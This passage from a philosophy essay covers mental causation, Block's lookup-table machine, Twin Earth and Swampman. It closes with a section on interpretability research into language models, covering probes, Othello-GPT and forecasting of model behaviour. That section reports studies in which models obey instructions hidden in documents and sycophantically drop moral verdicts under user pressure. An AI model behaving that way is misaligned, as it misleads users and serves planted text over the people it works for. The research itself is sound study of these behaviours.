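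The three principles look inconsistent, because the first two seem to require a strict law about decisions and arm movements, which the third rules out. Davidson answered that laws apply to events under particular descriptions. Suppose the most newsworthy event of the day is an explosion. No law of nature is about newsworthiness, but one may still cover the explosion under a physical description. Similarly, if Maria's decision caused her arm to rise, a strict law must cover the decision under some description. The third principle implies that this description cannot be mental, so Davidson concluded that it must be physical. Her decision is therefore a physical event, although decisions to vote for libraries need not have anything physical in common.

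Davidson based his case against strict laws on how we find out what people think. We ascribe to Maria the beliefs and wishes that make the best sense of everything she says and does, assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right. If she says after the meeting that she thought the motion was to close a library, we have to reconsider what she wanted when she raised her arm, even though the recording of her brain has not changed. A strict law from neural states to wishes would let us determine what she wanted from the recording alone, however badly the result fitted the rest of what she says and does. Davidson thought that we would then no longer be ascribing wishes.

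On this view, physics could still predict that Maria's arm will go up. Davidson also accepted rough psychological laws, such as that people who want a motion to pass usually vote for it, and rough laws connecting mental and physical events. Malcolm's neural laws would be rough too, since someone might grab Maria's arm. Davidson later described strict laws as relating how matter and forces are distributed throughout a whole region of space at one time to how they are distributed at another. Neuroscience has no such laws, so the scientists studying Maria's brain and the colleague who knows her opinions both rely on rules with exceptions, though the scientists' rules may have far fewer exceptions.

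Critics have questioned both the second and the third principles. Davidson's arguments for strict laws behind every cause seem to support only laws with exceptions, and nobody can yet state a law of the kind he had in mind. His reasons for excluding strict psychological laws are also incomplete. We could never list everything that might stop Maria from voting as she wishes, but we could hardly list everything that might stop a match from lighting either, and Davidson assumed that a strict physical law covers the match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the theory still lacks a clear argument from rationality to the absence of strict laws, and judges this a more serious problem than the charge that the theory makes the mind powerless.

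Davidson also held that two events alike in every physical respect must be alike in every mental respect. This appears to bring back strict laws, because if Maria's complete physical condition comes with a wish for a library, then anything in exactly that condition will have the same wish. He suggested that this dependence might have exceptions, which keeps the theory consistent but makes the mental depend less firmly on the physical than many physicalists would like.

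The charge that Davidson's theory makes the mind powerless dates from 1982, when Ted Honderich compared mental properties to the colour of fruit. In his example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes it, some green French pears make a grocer's scale read one pound because of their weight, not because they are green or French. If the strict law that covers Maria's decision refers only to its physical properties, then the fact that it was a decision to vote for the library might be as irrelevant to its effects as the pears' colour is to the scale's reading.

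Davidson replied that events cause other events however we describe them, so it makes no sense to ask which property an event acted through. That is hard to accept, since the question about the pears makes sense and has an obvious answer. A better reply is to consider what happens when something changes. If the grocer swaps the green pears for red ones of the same weight, the scale will still read one pound. If someone persuades Maria that the library would bankrupt the town, her arm will stay down. Kim could object that persuading her also changes her brain, so the test cannot separate the wish from the neural state. But the test needs to separate them only if they are different things, and Davidson held that her decision is a physical event.

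### Whether prediction makes a mind disappear

Even if neural explanations leave room for reasons, knowing how something works can make it seem less like a mind. In a 1948 report on intelligent machinery, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. When we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are little tempted to think it intelligent. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. Turing described an experiment in which someone plays chess against either a weak human player or a set of written rules that another person works through by hand. He said the player may find it quite difficult to tell which, and that he had tried a less ideal version of the experiment himself.

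The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky held a similar view. He wrote in 1961 that "intelligence" seems to mean little more than the performances we respect but do not understand. In 1965 he extended the point to the will, arguing that someone who thoroughly understands a machine feels no urge to credit it with volition. As a possible cause, he suggested that children learn to recognise and resent compulsion, and that adults who hear that laws control their behaviour wrongly treat this as another case of somebody forcing them.

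These claims are plausible about observers, but they would be poor accounts of what intelligence and will are. If being predictable destroyed a mind, Maria would lose hers when the scientists completed their theory and get it back if they lost their notes, although nothing about her had changed. People also predict their friends' behaviour all the time without thinking less of them. Lloyd's wife, for example, knew what he would order for lunch and presumably still believed he had a will.

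Finding the rules can still reveal something about the system that follows them. In a story that Dennett often used, a digger wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre once made a wasp do this forty times. He also found a colony whose wasps gave up the routine after two or three repetitions, though the popular version usually leaves this out. The wasp that kept checking seems less intelligent than she did at first because she doesn't use what she has just found out. The scientists might be able to predict Maria just as well, but they would predict that she changes her vote when she learns what the library would cost.

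### What people think about perfect prediction

Sam Harris, in a popular book against free will, used an imagined brain scanner to persuade readers that their freedom is an illusion. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, presented a more detailed version to 147 students at Georgia State University. In the story, a woman called Jill wears a scanner cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict everything she will think or decide, with 100% accuracy, before she is aware of it, but they cannot alter her brain activity. On election day, they correctly predict from her brain activity that she will vote for Smith for President and Green for Governor. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too.

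After excluding students who failed checks of attention or understanding, Nahmias and Thompson analysed 122 responses, given on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Jill voted for Governor of her own free will | 91% |
| Jill was responsible for how she voted for Governor | 90% |
| What Jill did during the experiment was "up to her" | 87% |
| If this technology existed, people would not have free will | 12% |
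| If this technology existed, people would not be morally responsible | 19% |

Belief in souls does not seem to have much effect on this. In a separate sample of 330 people, chosen to resemble the American population, 82% agreed that each person has a non-physical essence, but only 30% agreed that people without souls would lack free will.

Manipulation makes a great difference to whether people think an agent acted freely. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, found that most people do not see neural prediction as a threat to free will unless it also makes them worry that someone is manipulating the agent. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, gave two of the stories from that study to American adults and analysed 102 responses. 94% of participants thought Jill had chosen freely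 when the neuroscientists only predicted her vote, and none thought so when the neuroscientists manipulated her into voting for a different candidate. These results fit Minsky's guess that people resent compulsion, although most participants did not mistake prediction for compulsion. Nahmias and Thompson's explanation, which is close to Kim's principle, is that people feel their freedom is threatened when they think the brain is causing their actions in place of their conscious reasons.

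Rose and colleagues doubted that the participants had accepted the story. Among those who thought Jill had chosen freely, 69% said she could have voted for someone else even after the brain activity that predicted her vote, and 84% said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of how she was going to vote. Rose and colleagues concluded that people had read their own belief in undetermined choice into the story. If so, their answers do not show that they think free will is compatible with perfect prediction.

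This is a good objection, but "could" is ambiguous. Participants may have meant that Jill was able to vote differently and would have if she had wanted to, in which case the scanner would have shown something else. The story makes this reading more likely because it describes her changing her mind at the last second. Of those who thought that the manipulated Jill was not free, only 12% said she could have voted differently after the brain activity, although that activity settled her vote in both stories. Some participants may therefore have been judging whether anyone was controlling her.

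The participants read that other people could predict Jill but could not predict her themselves, which makes this a weak test of what Turing and Minsky claimed about observers who know the rules. The neuroscientists in the story, who correctly predicted everything she did for a month, might see her differently than the participants did.

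## Whether internal structure fixes what a state is about

Scientists who could both record and alter Maria's brain activity could find out which state makes her arm go up. They would still have to find out that the state had anything to do with a library. The mental content of a belief, desire or other mental state is what it is about. Without knowing the content of Maria's states, nobody could say whether her beliefs were true or whether she got what she wanted. One might expect someone who knew all her internal states, and the rule governing them, to be able to work out their content too.

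### Leibniz's mill

In *Monadology* (1714), the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until they could walk into it as into a mill. Inside they would find "only parts that work upon one another", and nothing that explained a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to simple substances, which have no parts. By a perception he meant any state that represents many things within a single thing, even if its owner is not aware of it, so the passage is about content as much as feeling.

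Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds two arguments in Leibniz's uses of the mill. In one, from his reply to John Locke, Leibniz argues that we cannot conceive how shapes and motions could produce thought, so matter does not think unless God adds thought to it by a miracle. A few lines earlier, he had used the same reasoning against Newton's theory of gravity, because nobody could conceive how matter could mechanically attract other matter. He was wrong about gravity. He may still have been right about thought, but the example shows how hard it is to tell an inexplicable fact from one that needs a different kind of explanation.

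Leibniz gives the other argument in a letter of 1702. He argues that perception requires something without parts, and that a brain cannot perceive because it has parts. The argument is valid, but it depends on his own definition of perception, which no materialist would accept.

The mill example shows that someone can watch every part of a machine move and still not know what any of its states represents. A visitor who looked only at the gears of an ordinary mill might also not realise that it grinds flour, but could find out by following the grain in and the flour out. A state's content might likewise depend on how the parts work together, or on what they are connected to outside the machine, so failing to see it among the parts is poor evidence that it does not exist.

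### Block's table of conversations

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses a machine that looks up its replies to argue against the view that anything able to talk sensibly about libraries has thoughts about libraries. That view would avoid the problem because it considers only the machine's behaviour, not its internal structure.

A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the remarks consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

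The machine could respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. If it complains about the nephew who brought it to the keyboard, it has no nephew in mind. Block compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which produces brilliant games but is no evidence that the person can play.

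Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He did not think the process had to resemble ours. If we met Martians who talked and traded with us, and then found that their psychology worked differently, he thought it would be crude prejudice to deny that they were intelligent. He also denied that his argument counts against every machine people design. A machine that could learn and solve problems for itself would have its own intelligence, even if engineers had built those abilities into it.

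The table is too big to build. If the judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each of thirty turns, the programmers would need replies for 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anyone who has an hour of sensible, unrestricted conversation with a real machine can therefore be sure that it does not rely on such a table. Behaviour can be good evidence about the inner process once we know how much a system can store. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was attacking the claim that sensible conversation is by definition enough for intelligence.

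### Whether a rock has the same structure

If the inner process matters, we need to know when two things have the same one. Machine functionalists answered that they do when they share a state table. Hilary Putnam first proposed machine functionalism, but by 1988 he had turned against it. As Chalmers (1996) explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Putnam argued that every ordinary object has every state table without inputs or outputs, so sharing such a table would not show that two things have the same inner process.

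Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock can be described as going through the same states as a machine that alternates between state 1 and state 2 once a minute. Changing radiation and gravity constantly affect the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice, and we can therefore group its conditions however we like. If "state 1" covers every condition the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "state 2" covers the rest, then the rock goes through 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, just as the machine does. A suitable grouping would match the rock to any other machine of this kind.

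Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also be such that it would behave correctly in circumstances that never arise. If a lorry had shaken the ground at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that belongs to neither group. A machine's table also has lines that a particular run never uses. If someone presses only A on the two-lamp box, its state stays at 1, and a rock can easily match that. But the box would have gone to state 2 if someone had pressed B, and nothing about the rock corresponds to this.

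This reply defeats the argument about the rock, but Chalmers found that a more elaborate object can meet the requirement too easily. Suppose a device keeps a complete record of its inputs. For each possible record, we can work out which state a given machine would be in after those inputs, and label the record with that state. The labels will then change as the machine's states would, whatever inputs arrive. If the device also has a dial whose settings can stand for starting states, it counts as having every state table that would produce its outputs. For example, such a device that always prints zero would count as a machine that tests each number to see whether it is prime and then prints zero regardless.

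This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Block. His machine's place in its list records everything the judge has typed so far. If we set aside what happens when the hour runs out, the machine may therefore count as having the same state table as a person who would say the same things. If so, a state table cannot capture the difference between Aunt Bertha and the machine.

Chalmers's solution was to require states to have parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, each belonging to a separate region of the system, and the rule specifies how each value depends on the others. A brain has billions of such parts. An object could still falsely imitate this structure if every part stored the whole history of all the parts, but even with three parts, the storage would triple at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger, so no such object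 is physically possible.

Chalmers admitted that this does not exclude the false cases in principle, and that the demand for separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory. He also accepted that one object can have several structures at once. Shagrir had argued in a separate work that such cases undermine the idea that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind, and in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* he examines whether other theories of implementation can avoid them. Even so, Chalmers's requirement makes it a matter of fact that Maria's brain has a structure that a rock and a list of conversations lack.

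### The same insides with different contents

Three well-known thought experiments suggest that even the right internal structure is not enough to fix what a state is about. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a very complicated formula, shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. It looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. Oscar, who lived on Earth, had a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same appearance, feelings and thoughts running through his head. Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ.

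Putnam argued that "water" on Earth did not cover XYZ even in 1750, although people then would have called either liquid water. He held that people use the word for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around them, and that they can be wrong about which liquids are the same. An Earth traveller who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been making a mistake that later chemists could correct.

Human bodies consist largely of water, so Oscar's counterpart could not be an exact physical copy of him. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this difficulty. He said he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two trees were the same. If people on Twin Earth swapped the two words, a molecule-for-molecule copy of Putnam would mean beech by "elm". Davidson thought the argument applied to beliefs and desires as well as to the meanings of words, since people can usually put their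 beliefs into words correctly.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, described a thought experiment that varies only how other people use a word. A patient who has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, so the patient's belief is false. Burge then imagined the same patient, with the same bodily history and the same words heard and spoken, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for other complaints, including the one in his thigh. There the patient has no belief about arthritis, because nobody has taught him a word for it, and what he tells his doctor may well be true.

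The patient does not seem to have a private notion of arthritis that covers thighs in both communities. When the doctor corrects him, he gives up his belief and asks what else could be wrong with his leg. If he had meant something of his own by the word, he could have replied that the doctor had misunderstood him.

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson imagines a duplicate of himself with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by "house", because he never learned the word. He believed that Swampman needs time to build up a history of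 dealings with houses and people, but he did not deny that an artificial or accidental creature could think.

This conclusion is harder to accept than the other two. Oscar and his counterpart both have beliefs about a liquid, and the only question is which liquid. On Davidson's view, Swampman has no beliefs at all, even though he would argue fluently that he has many.

### Narrow content

A common reply to all three cases is that the differences do not affect behaviour. When Oscar and his counterpart are thirsty, each reaches for the glass. Burge's patient says the same words to his doctor in both communities, and the two conversations diverge only if the doctors answer differently. Anyone who could predict Davidson could predict Swampman just as well. If two people have the same internal state, transition rule and inputs, they will make the same movements, or have the same probability of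 making them.

Some philosophers infer that such duplicates share a kind of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that could not be different unless the person were different inside. For Oscar and his counterpart, the shared content might be roughly that the clear, drinkable liquid found around here will quench their thirst. Burge's patient might believe in both communities that his thigh has the disease people call "arthritis". Swampman might have whatever narrow beliefs Davidson had when the lightning struck, and have them from his first moment.

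According to Davidson, Jerry Fodor argued that psychology should deal only with states defined by what is inside the person, while Stephen Stich wanted a new science to replace our ordinary talk of beliefs altogether. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, argued like Fodor that psychologists should classify states by what is inside the person.

Narrow content, if it exists, is enough to predict movements. But this is weak evidence that it exists, because the scientists already predict Maria's movements from her neural state without mentioning content. It is also hard to say what the narrow content of a belief is, because the words one might use to describe it, such as "liquid" and "disease", have meanings that may also depend on the speaker's surroundings. One proposal avoids this problem by treating narrow content as a rule that gives an ordinary content for each possible environment,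 much as the word "here" picks out a different place depending on where someone says it. However, one must already know how an environment helps to fix content to write down the rule.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne pointed out that narrow content exists in a trivial sense. If we assigned the same content to every possible thought, duplicates would never differ in content, but the assignment would be useless. The important question is whether some interesting assignment is narrow. According to Bourget and Mendelovici's *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* (2021), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conclude in their book that every version of the idea is either false or pointless.

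The most serious difficulty with replacing ordinary content with narrow content is that narrow content alone does not determine whether a belief is true. The patient's belief about his thigh is false in one community and may be true in the other, although its narrow content is the same in both.

Davidson thought that philosophers on both sides had assumed too much, because a belief can be a state entirely inside a person's body even though we identify it partly by its causes outside. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery may be physically identical, and each is inside its owner's wallet, but only one of them came from the bank. If beliefs are like this, the scientists are right to look inside Maria for the state that moved her arm, but they will also have to look outside her to learn what that state was about.

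### Covariation

Philosophers disagree about which outside facts matter. On the simplest account, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. A brain state that occurs when and only when a dog is in view would represent dogs.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe two problems that Fodor found with the view that a state represents whatever causes it. The first is that a dog causes a state by way of a pattern of light and an image on the retina, so it is unclear why the state should represent the dog rather than the pattern. The second, which Fodor called the disjunction problem, concerns mistakes. Suppose that in bad light a horse sets off the same state. We would like to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents the whole class of dogs and horses in bad light, and is never mistaken.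 Leibniz had noticed a related difficulty in his 1702 letter, when he remarked that a mirror can hold a very accurate image of something without perceiving it.

Fodor's solution was that one causal link depends on the other. Horses set off the state only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped setting it off, horses would too, but dogs would still set it off if horses stopped. This seems right for ordinary mistakes, though it is less clear how it separates the dog from the pattern of light.

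To apply this account to Maria, the scientists would need to know what sets off each of her states across a wide range of situations, including many that never occur. Her transition rule would give them part of this. It specifies how her brain responds to every pattern of light that reaches her eyes, but not whether dogs, holograms or something else produce those patterns where she lives. The scientists would also need to find out which links depend on which, perhaps by breaking one and seeing whether the other survives.

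### Function

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that what a state represents depends on its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but hearts exist because pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is their function. On her account, a state likewise represents dogs if earlier states of that kind helped animals survive by guiding their responses to dogs. If a horse seen in bad light triggers the state, the state misrepresents the horse as a dog, which is a failure of function, as when a heart stops pumping.

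The account can allow more than one answer about what a state represents. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are usually flies. Natural selection favoured the state that triggers the snap because it led to a meal, but philosophers still dispute whether the state represents a fly, food or a moving speck.

Swampman poses a different problem, because he has no ancestors and nothing in him has a function of this kind. Landau and Keren report that Nicholas Shea, a British philosopher, accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that functions can also come from learning. Once Swampman has dealt with the world for a while and feedback has strengthened his successful responses, his states can represent things. Shea's version also applies more easily to abilities that evolution cannot have prepared people for, such as recognising a library.

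The scientists could learn from Maria's internal states which later processes use a given state and what they do with it, which is an important part of the evidence for what the state is about. They would also need her history, or her species' history, to know which of the state's effects explain why she has it. A complete recording of her brain today would contain that history only to the extent that it has left traces there.

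### Interpretation

David Lewis, one of the philosophers who answered Scriven's proof, posed almost exactly this question in his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He answered that the right account of Karl is the one that best satisfies several constraints together. Karl should mostly believe what his evidence supports and want what someone with his life would want, and his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Davidson's account of how we ascribe beliefs and wishes is similar.

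On this approach, Maria as a whole has the belief about the library, and no single brain state has to carry it. The scientists might therefore find no single state that represents the library, even though she believes that the town needs a library.

Two different interpretations might fit a person equally well. Davidson accepted that some such indeterminacy is unavoidable. Lewis thought that if two such interpretations ever perfectly satisfied every constraint we had found, there must be others we had missed. The approach also needs a further condition to exclude Block's machine, because an interpreter who considered only its conversation would attribute Aunt Bertha's opinions to it.

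The scientists would be unusually well placed to interpret Maria. From her internal states and the transition rule, they could calculate how she would answer any question and what she would do in any situation, including situations her closest friends have never seen her in. But the calculation would describe her answers and actions only as sounds and movements. To interpret these, the scientists would need to know what she has seen and heard, what is around her, and how her neighbours use the words she uses.

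The accounts differ on whether Swampman can think about dogs in his first minute. Fodor's account implies that he can, because dogs would already set off the same state in him as they did in Davidson, while Millikan's and Shea's imply that he cannot yet. Lewis's interpreter would have to decide how much it matters that Swampman was formed from a tree and has no past as a person. The scientists could record every particle in Swampman's head without settling which account is right, because the philosophers already agree about what is in his head.

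## Reading beliefs and intentions from artificial neural networks

Researchers can record every number an artificial neural network computes, though nobody can record every particle in Swampman's head or every nerve pulse in Maria's. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network then recalculates every list in a series of layers, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. From the last token's final list, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

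A network's weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and they act as a transition rule. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers can see all of these numbers, change any of them, and restart the network from the same state as often as they like, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) noted in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, but nobody can do this with Maria.

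Someone with a copy of a language model's weights can predict its output exactly by running the copy on the same text with the same random draws, provided the arithmetic is also done in the same way. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect its result. With three significant figures, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Different hardware may add in a different order, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, after which the texts may have little in common.

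A standard language model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next, so anyone with the weights can recompute its activations from the text so far. Von Foerster's method of replacing an internal state with a history of inputs and outputs therefore works for these models without losing information.

A complete recording of a network's activations doesn't come with labels such as "believes that Paris is in France" or "intends to refuse", so researchers still have to work out what the activations represent. Jonas and Kording had a similar difficulty with a processor, even though they knew its every voltage. Testing behaviour is not enough either, because networks with different internal states can pass the same tests.

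### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that someone trains to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose the information is whether a sentence is true. The researcher runs the network on many sentences, some true and some false, and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then looks for a list of numbers w and a constant b that make

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

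close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The probe is linear because w·h is just a weighted sum of the activations. Training changes w and b but leaves the network alone. The final test uses new sentences, and the probe receives only their activations, never the words.

A probe's score means little without a baseline. An untrained network with random weights still passes on some information about its input, so a probe trained on its activations can do better than chance. A more powerful probe may also compute the answer from simpler information in the activations, so the network may never have computed it.

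The network may also make no use of what a probe reads. Imagine a layer with two activations, h₁ and h₂, where the output depends only on h₁. If h₂ happens to record whether the text is in French, a probe can detect French perfectly, but changing h₂ will never change the output. Making that change and running the rest of the calculation is an intervention. In a real network, researchers often add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations,

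h′ = h + αw

and check whether the output changes as it should if the information had been different. The test isn't foolproof. A large α can produce activations that no text would ever produce, and the network's response to them may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

### Othello-GPT

In the best-known worked example, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data contained only sequences of moves, written with 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. It did not include the rules or a picture of the board.

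After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory alone cannot explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the team removed from the training data all games that started with one particular move, out of four possible openings.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% error rate on an untrained network. More powerful, nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the team altered its activations until the probe gave a different reading for one square, then compared the network's predictions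 with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. For boards that no legal game could reach, the average was only 0.06.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry. They trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were right up to 99.6% of the time. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white had reached only 75%, because a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. If we write ownership and turn each as +1 or −1, colour is their product, which no weighted sum of the two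 can reproduce. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could also change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the linear probe for ownership with a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and the best possible score. The activations therefore contain the results of captures, which are the hard part of working out the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of language model on Othello and also found support for an internal board.

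The internal board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the full board. They suggested that the network may have a shortcut for endgames, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Similar networks can also be easy to mislead. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested larger board-game models against opponents designed to expose their errors, and for most of the models at least one opponent succeeded nearly every time.

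### Predicting what a model will do

The board state represented in Othello-GPT's activations depends on moves already made. Reading an intention would require finding information in the activations about what the network is going to do. Reasoning models are the obvious place to look, because they write out a long chain of working before they answer.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) studied four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusing a request, obeying an instruction hidden in a document, and siding with a user who is in the wrong. Depending on the model and behaviour, between 23% and 88% of the prompts produced the behaviour in some of ten runs but not others. To locate the decision, the researchers cut each response off after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from there.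 They used the share of endings that showed the behaviour to estimate how likely it was at that point.

They then trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the sentence, and tested it on new prompts. The probe identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, and its accuracy was above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Its probability estimates were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 for the three behaviours above, and by 0.2 to 0.3 for the others, which used multiple-choice questions. Some of this error is unavoidable. If the true probability is one half, even a perfect forecast will differ from the share observed in ten runs by 0.12 on average.

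The probe clearly beat both baselines, random guessing and always predicting the average. But neither baseline uses the reasoning the model has written so far, so the comparison does not show whether activations predict better than a careful reader of that reasoning could.

Kortukov and colleagues also trained a probe only on final answers, after the behaviour had happened. It was much worse at predicting the outcome from early sentences, so the signs of a coming refusal differ from the signs of a refusal already written. Kortukov and colleagues suggested that the predictive signals capture the model's intentions. That goes beyond the evidence, because the predictive probe learned how often a behaviour happens, and a tendency to do something is different from an intention to do it. For example, a smoker who sincerely intends to quit may still be 90% likely to smoke tomorrow.

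The team also used a probe to steer the models. A program generated several candidates for each next sentence and kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. In one model, this raised the rate of short-sighted choices from 46% to 89%, or lowered it to 5%. This is a lot of control, but the program only selects text and never edits the activations, so it doesn't intervene on an internal state.

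In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) retrained a copy of a model to forecast the model's behaviour, and compared its forecasts with those of readers. Given one record of the model's prompt, reasoning and answer, the copy had to estimate how likely the model was to repeat its answer in another run, and how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. They scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the cases in exactly the right order and 0 if there is no relation.

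For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.740 on repeated answers, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.224 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.267 after reading the same records. On the effect of removing parts of the prompt, the forecaster scored 0.653, GPT-5.4 scored 0.417 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.522. The comparison was uneven because the two readers had no practice with Qwen3.5-2B, but the records evidently contain information that a capable reader misses.

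Tests on a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, show where the forecaster's success came from.

| Forecaster | Removing parts of the prompt | Repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained copy, full record | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| Retrained copy, without the reasoning | 0.714 | 0.316 |
| Same design, trained from random weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Unchanged copy with a new output stage | 0.245 | 0.475 |

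The unchanged copy computes the same activations as the original model would on the same text, so using it comes closest here to reading the model's own internal state. It did worse than the retrained copy on both tasks, and it did worse even than a forecaster trained from scratch at predicting the effect of removing parts. Access to the internal state was less useful than learning how the model's texts relate to its behaviour. The reasoning helped predict repeated answers but hardly helped predict the effect of removals. The forecasters also transferred poorly to new kinds of problems. One trained on two sets of problems scored only 0.005 on repeated answers in a third set, of logic puzzles, until the team retrained it on them.

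Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, directly measured what internal states add to a record of behaviour. Sycophancy is giving way to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. For each of 240 moral cases, they wrote the model's first verdict themselves, added a reply from the user, and measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. In one case, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversal on this case from 12% to 94% in one model and from 49% to 60% in another built on the same base.

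They wanted to predict which cases a finished model would give way on, using an earlier version of it or a sibling, meaning a model that developers had trained from the same base by another route. Let E₁ be the squared prediction error when the forecast uses only the earlier version's or sibling's responses without pressure. Let E₂ be the error after adding its responses under pressure, and E₃ the error after adding its activations as well. The contribution of the activations is

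D = (E₂ − E₃) / E₁

D was as high as 0.26 for a sibling of a large model and between 0.07 and 0.18 for the base models. It was at most 0.02 for the version that had just been through preference training, in which developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, because that version's behaviour already predicted nearly everything. Activations from unrelated models also helped, by up to about 0.03 to 0.11, so some of the contribution was not specific to the model's family.

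Internal states therefore added most where behaviour was a poor guide. But the activations came from relatives of the finished model, so the study shows what can be learned about one model from another rather than what a model is about to do. Huang and Cai also cautioned that being able to read information from a network is not evidence that the network uses it.

### When a representation counts as a belief

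Some philosophers deny that a language model could have beliefs, because all it does is predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein replied that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and we keep track of many truths as a result. A network might likewise keep track of truth because doing so helps it predict text. They proposed four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

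- Accuracy: what a probe reads from it is mostly true, on subjects where the model should know the truth.
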